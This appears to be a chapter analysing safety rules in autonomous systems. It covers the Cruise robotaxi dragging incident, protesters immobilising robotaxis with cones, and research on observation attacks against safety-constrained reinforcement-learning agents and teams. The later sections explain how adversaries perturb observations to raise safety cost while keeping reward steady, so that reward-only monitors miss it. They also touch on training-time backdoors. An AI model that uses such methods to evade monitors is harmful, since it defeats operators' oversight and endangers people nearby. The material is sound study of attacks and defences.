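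The location of the impact affected how the car responded. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors it used to track objects. The lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her. The protocol treated a side collision as less severe, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

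Even then it should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car did not treat its position as a place to stop. It drove on at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian with it. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some impact and not driven on without investigating. Cruise said its own analysis found the same causes.

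The protocol correctly applied its rule for side collisions, but there had been no side collision. The rule was at fault as well as the sensors and the map, because it let the car move again based on a single estimate of where a person was, when its sensors could barely detect her.

Another hand-written rule ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The car treated this as a mechanical fault and stopped, without ever identifying the person underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

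Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also questions whether the first impact was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. Human drivers take at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that a computer can respond faster, and that the car would have had just enough time if it had reacted as soon as she landed in its lane. He also points out that the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across that lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Koopman is criticizing the car's predictions more than its collision protocol, and a better protocol would not have fixed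 them.

### A "minimal risk" that was not minimal

Cruise made its cars pull over after a collision or a fault to get them out of active traffic, since a car that stops in a lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. Stranded robotaxis were already a serious complaint in San Francisco. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported in July that the city's fire chief had counted 66 incidents involving the cars since May 2022, including blocked fire engines. Koopman guesses that such criticism may have influenced Cruise's design. This is plausible, but the published documents do not confirm it.

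The industry calls the state that the car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the name overstates the requirement. The standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. This vagueness mattered here because a car that stays where it is with a person underneath and a car that drags her to the kerb both end up stationary. The car at the kerb is further from traffic, so a rule that judges only where the car stops will favour dragging her, even though that does more harm.

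Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be under it. It should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over, after standing still for only a twentieth of a second. Waiting several seconds would have barely delayed other traffic.

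Handing the decision to a person might not have been enough on its own. The remote staff could see and hear the collision, yet Cruise at first classified it as minor based on their description. To be reliable, such a rule also has to specify what the person must check before letting the car move.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, quotes Cruise's description of the defect: the cars might pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said that with the new software the car would have remained stationary after the collision on 2 October. That fixes the known case, but Cruise does not explain in its description how a car should recognise when pulling over is undesirable.

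Only five of the 2,759 reports from Cruise that NHTSA examined involved a collision with a pedestrian. With so few cases, a fault in a rule for such collisions can stay hidden for a long time, and the first case to reveal it may be severe. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025.

### Traffic cones on the hood

Three months before the collision, protesters had found a way to deliberately stop the cars. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars, objected to companies using San Francisco as a testing ground. In July 2023, before a state vote on expanding the taxi services, it posted a video telling people to find a traffic cone, check that a driverless car was empty, and place the cone gently on its hood.

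Activists used traffic cones to immobilize driverless cars from both Cruise and Waymo. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people running up to a car with a cone, after which its side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times, and each car remained stuck until someone removed the cone.

It has never become entirely clear why the cars stopped. Neither company answered the reporters' questions. Waymo said the protesters' understanding of its cars was "incorrect" but did not give the correct explanation, and SFist's *Pranksters claim they can stop self driving cars with orange cones* (2023) notes that both companies avoided confirming or denying the effect.

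The protesters suspected that the cone partly blocked the roof lidar, according to a report that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023). A reader's comment there, signed Brad Templeton, calls the stop a deliberate feature of cars designed to be extremely cautious for the first few years. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher interviewed by KQED, likewise said that designers program such cars conservatively because a safety violation would be so serious. However, Wan had studied open-source driving software, not Cruise's or Waymo's systems.

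These explanations are compatible, because a blocked sensor stops a car only if someone has decided that it should. Cruise had made such decisions in a five-level scale of faults, which appears in Exponent's report. At the most serious level, the car stops in its lane, shifts into park and turns on its hazard lights. This closely resembles what the reporters saw, although a car could also turn on its hazard lights when it stops for another reason. A hand-written fallback action therefore probably kept the cars in place, at least in Cruise's case. The trigger may have been a blocked sensor, an unknown object on the hood, or a cone that the software took for roadworks directly ahead.

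Stopping is easy to defend either way, because a cone on the hood could hide a child from the sensors or fall off in front of another vehicle, and an empty car has no driver to get out and remove it. The weakness is how long the car stays stopped. Waiting for staff makes sense after a rare accident, but anyone with a cone can force the car to wait, easily and as often as they like. The attack surface is the outside of the car, and exploiting it takes no technical knowledge.

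The protesters did no physical damage, but stopping taxis with cones added to a problem they were complaining about, because a stationary taxi blocks buses and fire engines whether a cone or a software fault has stopped it. The harm from too much caution therefore falls mostly on people outside the car, and a designer writing a safety rule to prevent collisions can easily overlook them.

### When the person is the obstacle

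There seem to be no published tests of whether a cone still stops a Waymo. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that by 2026 Waymo's cars drove more assertively than in their first years in San Francisco, but still would not move when a person was very close, which people had also learned to exploit.

In *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, Griffith describes how a man stopped a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026. He punched its windows, tried to lift it, and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. They called Waymo, which said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it. The software also did not let passengers drive. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave. In 2024, a man effectively disabled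 a stopped car with passengers inside by trying to cover its sensors. Covering sensors can evidently keep a car in place, which makes the protesters' guess about the cones more believable but does not confirm it.

Griffith observes that a taxi driver would have driven off. But a car that pulls away with a man pressed against it may run him over or drag him, and the Cruise collision shows how much harm this can do when a car mislocates a person. Waymo's rule protects the person outside, even an attacker, and leaves the passengers to rely on locked doors. One of them told reporters that passengers deserve more safety than that. In Los Angeles, five men surrounded another rider's car. He said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet. The car's cameras were also recording the men.

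An exception for attacks would need a definition of an attack. If shouting and banging on a window were enough, the car might drive away from someone trying to warn about a child under the wheels. A remote employee could identify an attack more reliably than a formula, but in January Waymo's staff were on the phone with the passengers and still kept the car where it was. Any change would therefore have to cover what both the remote staff and the software may do.

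Automated cars are sometimes not cautious enough, so making them less cautious in general would not solve the problem. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo took its taxis off highways on 19 May 2026 and filed a recall in June, after its cars had driven into highway construction zones 13 times. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo car that tried on 6 November to get past police vehicles that were slowing freeway traffic so that officers could clear debris. It also mentions a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, when driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions. Less cautious cars would have cleared the junctions sooner, but they would also have been more likely to drive past the police.

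## Attacks on the observations of safety-constrained teams

An adversary who tampers with a machine's sensors or software may be able to make it break its safety rule while it appears to work normally. In an *observation attack*, the adversary leaves the agent's policy unchanged but slightly alters what the agent senses, so that a policy that is safe with true observations chooses a harmful action.

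Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied attacks on the observations of teams trained to respect cost limits. They claim that the rules meant to keep a team safe can also make it easier to attack.

### When a higher reward means more danger

Research on these attacks began with single agents. Early observation attacks on reinforcement learning tried to lower an agent's reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that such attacks often leave a safety-constrained agent safe. In one of their tasks, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or speeding. An attack designed to minimise reward cut it by about 12 per cent and left the cost at zero. An attack designed to maximise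 reward increased it by 11 per cent and raised the cost from 0.16 to 184 in episodes of 200 steps.

Suppose the best policy that obeys the safety limit earns a reward of 100. Any policy that earns more must break the limit, because otherwise it would be the best safe policy. An attack that pushes an agent's reward above 100 has therefore made the agent unsafe. The reward rose in four of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. It fell sharply in the other two, but the cost still rose.

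They also prove that the best policy within a cost limit has a cost equal to the limit whenever breaking the limit would earn more reward. Suppose the limit is 5, and a cautious policy has a cost of 3 and earns a reward of 100, while a reckless policy has a cost of 23 and earns 200. An agent that follows the reckless policy in one episode out of ten, and the cautious policy in the rest, has an average cost of 5 and earns an average of 110, so the cautious policy was not the best one. Any increase in cost therefore takes an agent with the best policy over the limit.

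Without an attack, the trained agents' average costs were between 0 and 4.6, below the cost limit of 5, but the attacks still worked. A car can have a cost of zero while driving just below the speed limit, where a small error is enough to push it over.

### What the adversary knows and changes

Zhu and colleagues extend this work to teams. They argue that agents in a constrained team rely on each other to stay within shared limits, which makes their behaviour more predictable and so easier to target. In the doorway example, if robot 2 always waits while robot 1 goes through, an adversary who wants a collision only has to deceive robot 2.

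The adversary in their study knows a great deal: the state of the whole environment, every agent's policy, and the neural networks that predict future reward and cost. It can change much less. It alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents, and each observed number can change only by a small amount, ε. It cannot control any agent's actions or alter what the other agents sense. It also acts only after training. (Other attacks start earlier. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, describe a backdoor planted during training, which makes an agent act unsafely when a chosen trigger appears.)

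Few real adversaries would have so much information. Zhu and colleagues assume it to find the worst case, which is reasonable for a safety audit. Their results are better evidence of what a well-informed insider might do than of what an outsider might do.

The adversary wants to increase the team's total cost without lowering its reward, so that an operator who monitors only reward will not notice. Liu and colleagues justify this idea of stealth by arguing that task performance is usually easy to measure, while a safety violation may become visible only when something crashes. Their argument holds for collisions, but much less for speed limits or joint angles, which a machine can measure continuously.

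### How the rest of the team compensates

A team can partly correct for a deceived member. Suppose two robots carry a tray that must not tilt by more than 5 degrees. If a false height reading makes one robot lift its end too far, the other can lift its own end to match.

Zhu and colleagues derive this compensation from the constraint. They consider a team that is exactly at its safety limit, in which the unaffected agents choose the most rewarding actions that keep the team within it. For a small deviation, staying at the limit requires

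change in cost due to the compromised agents + change due to the others = 0

If the compromised agents push the cost up, the others must therefore push it down by the same amount. The derivation proves that a sufficient correction exists, assuming the unaffected agents can influence the cost and respond in the best possible way. Trained agents may not make that correction, because their policies are fixed and they see only part of the situation. The second robot, for example, can react only once the tilt shows up in its own observations, and by then the cup on the tray may have fallen.

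There is some evidence that the other agents partly compensate when one is deceived. In a simulated junction without traffic lights, Zhu and colleagues deceived one of six vehicles and tried to predict how the others would change their actions. Predictions that included compensation matched the vehicles' next actions more closely than those that didn't, especially when the cost was high.

Deceiving several agents at once can also cause more harm than the sum of the harms from deceiving each one alone. At the doorway, deceiving one robot into entering may do no harm if the other waits, but deceiving both causes a collision. Errors can instead cancel out, as when two deceived robots both lift the tray too high.

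### A limit on the added cost

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost that an attack at a single time step can add:

added cost ≤ 2 m² ε L c ( p + γ / (1 − γ) )

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of compromised agents | 1 or 3 |
| ε | Largest change to any observed number | 0.06 |
| L | How strongly an agent's choice of action responds to a changed observation | 1 |
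| c | How much one agent can influence the cost | 1 |
| p | Highest possible chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step | 1 |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.99 |

The number of agents is squared because it matters in two ways. Each compromised agent adds up to Lε to the chance that the team's joint action changes. Each one also adds to the harm that a changed joint action can do. In the example, the bound is

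one compromised agent: 2 × 1 × 0.06 × 1 × 1 × (1 + 99) = 12

three compromised agents: 2 × 9 × 0.06 × 1 × 1 × (1 + 99) = 108

Compromising three agents instead of one multiplies the bound by nine, while tripling ε only triples it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that compromising more agents may do more damage than altering each agent's observations more.

But the formula gives only an upper bound, and in this example that bound, 108, is too high to be useful. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway.

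For an attack that lasts the whole episode, the main theorem adds a term that grows with the cube of the number of agents. This term seems unnecessary, because the appendix derives a bound for an attack lasting a fixed number of steps, and extending it to an endless attack gives 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step bound, with no cubic term. In the example, this bound is 1,200 for one agent and 10,800 for three. With three compromised agents, L would have to be below 0.01 for the bound to be informative, and an agent that insensitive would probably barely react to its surroundings.

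### Six agents and two robot hands

The most detailed experiment uses a simulation in which six agents control two robot hands that turn two objects around each other. The cost is the number of times one particular finger moves too far. The table shows the results when the adversary could change the observations of three agents by up to 0.06. "Noise" means random changes of up to the same size, and "attack" means the version of the attack in which the adversary directly tries to raise the cost.

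| Algorithm | Cost: no attack | Cost: noise | Cost: attack | Reward: no attack | Reward: noise | Reward: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 497.4 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 597.4 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 609.7 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 501.9 | 552.4 |

The attack increased the cost for all four algorithms and never reduced the reward. MAPPO-Lag, a version of PPO for teams with an adjustable penalty on cost, provides the clearest evidence that a deliberate attack is worse than a faulty sensor. Its cost stayed at zero with random noise but rose to 21.4 under attack.

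Random noise was as harmful as the attack for MACPO and HASAC-Lag. An ordinary sensor fault of this size could have nearly doubled MACPO's cost without an adversary. The attack's only advantage in these two cases was that it was harder to notice, because noise lowered the reward by about 5 per cent for MACPO and 8 per cent for HASAC-Lag. Even that advantage is small. An operator might not notice MACPO's average drop of 29 in a single episode, because its reward under noise had a standard deviation of 55.

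The measured costs grew more slowly than the bound, which rises ninefold when three agents are compromised instead of one. With three compromised agents, the attack added 1.6 times as much cost as with one for MACPO, 2.4 times as much for HASAC-Lag, 2.6 for MAPPO-Lag and 3.2 for WCMASAC. One reason may be that the cost depends on a single finger. If one agent controls that finger, its chance of being among the randomly chosen agents triples, from one in six to one in two.

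Larger changes to the observations did not always do more harm. In tests with WCMASAC, the attack was most effective when ε, which sets the size of the changes, was about 0.06.

Zhu and colleagues also show that their attack tends to do more harm than those of Liu and colleagues, which do not account for compensation. The difference is modest. For MAPPO-Lag with three compromised agents, the older cost attack reached a cost of 18.6, compared with 21.4 for the new one. In seven of the 24 such cost comparisons in the appendix, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The appendix does not make the same statistical comparison between the attack and random noise.

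The new attack also took about 0.6 seconds to compute at each time step. A simulation can pause for that long, but a real hand would keep moving, so the adversary would need a faster method or a slower target.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that share a machine. Besides the hands, Zhu and colleagues tested six agents that jointly control a simulated cheetah. The cost again rose with the number of compromised agents for all four algorithms. The vehicles at the junction are the only physically separate agents, and the detailed results for them cover just one compromised vehicle and one algorithm. It remains uncertain how well the findings apply to a fleet of robots or cars.

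### Did the constraints make the teams vulnerable?

These experiments show that constrained teams can be attacked, but not that the constraints help the attacker, which is the central claim. To test that, Zhu and colleagues would have needed to attack similar teams without constraints. All four algorithms in the study enforce constraints during training, and neither the main paper nor its appendices include an unconstrained team. Adding one would have been easy, since MAPPO-Lag and HASAC-Lag each add a cost penalty to an existing algorithm, and switching off the penalty would have left the learner otherwise identical.

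The study by Zhu and colleagues does not measure predictability. A shared safety limit plausibly makes agents more predictable, but so does any task that requires coordination. Two robots rewarded for carrying a tray together have to anticipate each other's movements even without a safety rule. The study also cites earlier attacks that lowered the reward of ordinary teams by exploiting teammates' responses.

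Their theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite effect, because the unaffected agents correct a deceived member's mistakes to keep the team within its limit. A team without a limit would not have that reason. Constraints may therefore make a team both easier to predict and better at limiting the damage, and only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

That experiment would have to report each team's total cost under attack as well as the cost the attack added. Suppose an attack raises a constrained team's cost from 0 to 21 and an unconstrained team's from 200 to 210. The attack added about twice as much cost to the constrained team, but that team's total is still a tenth of the other's. The unconstrained team may have been breaking the rule so often that an adversary could hardly make it worse. Reporting only the added cost would make the constraint look harmful.

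Researchers could test this better by training the same team under several cost limits, from none to very strict, and measuring how accurately an observer could predict each agent's actions. They would then apply the same attack and the same amount of random noise to every team. If Zhu and colleagues are right, stricter limits should make the agents more predictable and widen the gap between the harm done by the attack and the harm done by the noise. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis but doesn't justify removing a safety constraint.

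### Attacks without access to the controller

An adversary may need less information than Zhu and colleagues assume. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked single agents without access to their policies or to the networks that predict their reward and cost. They had only 20 recordings of safe behaviour from each agent and a simulator of the same task to practise in.

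Fan and colleagues tested an attack on agents' observations in five simulated tasks, using three sizes of change for each task. The agents' average costs were between 0 and 1.14 without an attack, and between 12 and 257 with the largest changes. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and size. In a driving simulator, it raised the average number of steps spent speeding from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the reward fell by less than 4 per cent.

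Recordings of another agent doing the same task were about as useful as recordings of the agent under attack. A company that keeps its controller secret but publishes examples of safe driving, perhaps to help others train safe systems, could therefore still give an adversary the data it needs.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack or the 5 runs with random noise. These results, unlike the MACPO results, are good evidence that a deliberate attack can be far more dangerous than noise of the same size.

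The adversary in this test altered data inside the robot's perception software after the software had processed the camera image. The researchers did not try to deceive the camera from outside, so an attacker using this method would first have to break into the software. The attack was also easy to notice, because anyone watching could see the robot leave the track.

### Training agents under attack

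The most direct defence is *adversarial training*, in which the agent learns while an attack alters its observations. Liu and colleagues increased the strength of the attack gradually, since a strong attack at the start could stop the agent from exploring. The table compares ordinary safe agents with agents trained against the attack that raises reward. It shows their costs under the same kind of attack and their rewards without any attack.

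| Task | Cost, ordinary training | Cost, adversarial training | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 78.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, running | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 89.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 20.0 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circling | 80.6 | 3.0 | 34% |

Adversarial training brought the cost below the limit of 5 in every task except one. However, the agents also earned 11 to 49 per cent less reward when nobody was attacking them. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

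Liu and colleagues tested these agents with changes to observations of the same size as in training. Fan and colleagues later tested some of the same agents with their own attack and changes of up to 0.10, two to four times the size used in training. They also tested agents trained with *regularisation*, which penalises an agent if its choice of action differs too much between true and altered observations. The table shows average costs under attack.

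| Training | Car, circling | Drone, circling | Drone, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, against the reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, against the cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regularisation, original version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation, using the cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training now gave little protection, and on one task the agents trained this way did worse than ordinary ones. This is probably partly because the agents had never faced such large changes. Fan and colleagues tested only one agent for each combination of task and defence, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. Still, a designer cannot assume that training against one attack protects an agent from a stronger or different one.

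Regularisation did better here, although Liu and colleagues had found it unreliable in their own tests. It also reduced performance. In the drone running task, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and one version not shown in the table earned almost no reward. Some of the protection may come from the agents doing less.

More cautious driving seems to help as well. Fan and colleagues tested cars trained with a different constrained algorithm. These cars drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary safe car. They had no cost when the changes were 0.10 or smaller, and at 0.20 their costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary safe car. Both kinds of car had learned under constraints, which is evidence against the idea that constraints alone make agents vulnerable. Their margin below the speed limit seems to have mattered more.

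Owners of demonstration data could also try to make their recordings less useful to an attacker. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recordings or mixed in episodes of random behaviour. This reduced the harm in one task but made the recordings much worse for training legitimate agents. In another task, the attack sometimes did more harm than with clean recordings.

All of these defences have been tested on single agents. Zhu and colleagues suggest training teams against coordinated attacks but have not tried it. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) instead aims to certify that a policy stays safe when an adversary alters its observations.

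### Monitoring the safety cost

Zhu and colleagues also propose monitoring both cost and reward. A system could compare the cost its networks predict with the cost it observes, or raise an alarm when the cost increases while the reward stays normal. They have not tested this either, but their results suggest it would work for MAPPO-Lag. Its team normally had a cost of zero, so an increase to 21.4 would be obvious. MACPO's cost rose from 66.1 to 129.8, but its standard deviation under attack was about 42, so a monitor might need several episodes to confirm an attack.

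The monitor must also measure the cost independently. If it relies on the same falsified data as the agents, it may report that everything is normal. The robot hands could have a second sensor on the finger, connected to the monitor but not to the agents. Even then, the monitor can detect a violation only after it has happened, which may be soon enough when a finger bends too far but not when a car hits a pedestrian.

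The four algorithms in Zhu and colleagues' study apply their limits during training, so nothing blocked unsafe actions during the attack. A shield could block such actions before they caused a violation, but a shield can also fail if its readings are false, as in the water tank example.

Fan and colleagues' driving controller included a filter that adjusted the policy's actions to control speed, but the attack still made the car speed. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the filter used true or altered observations. The car sped for only about 12 steps in episodes of up to 1,001, so the filter may have limited the speeding, but they did not test the same controller without it.
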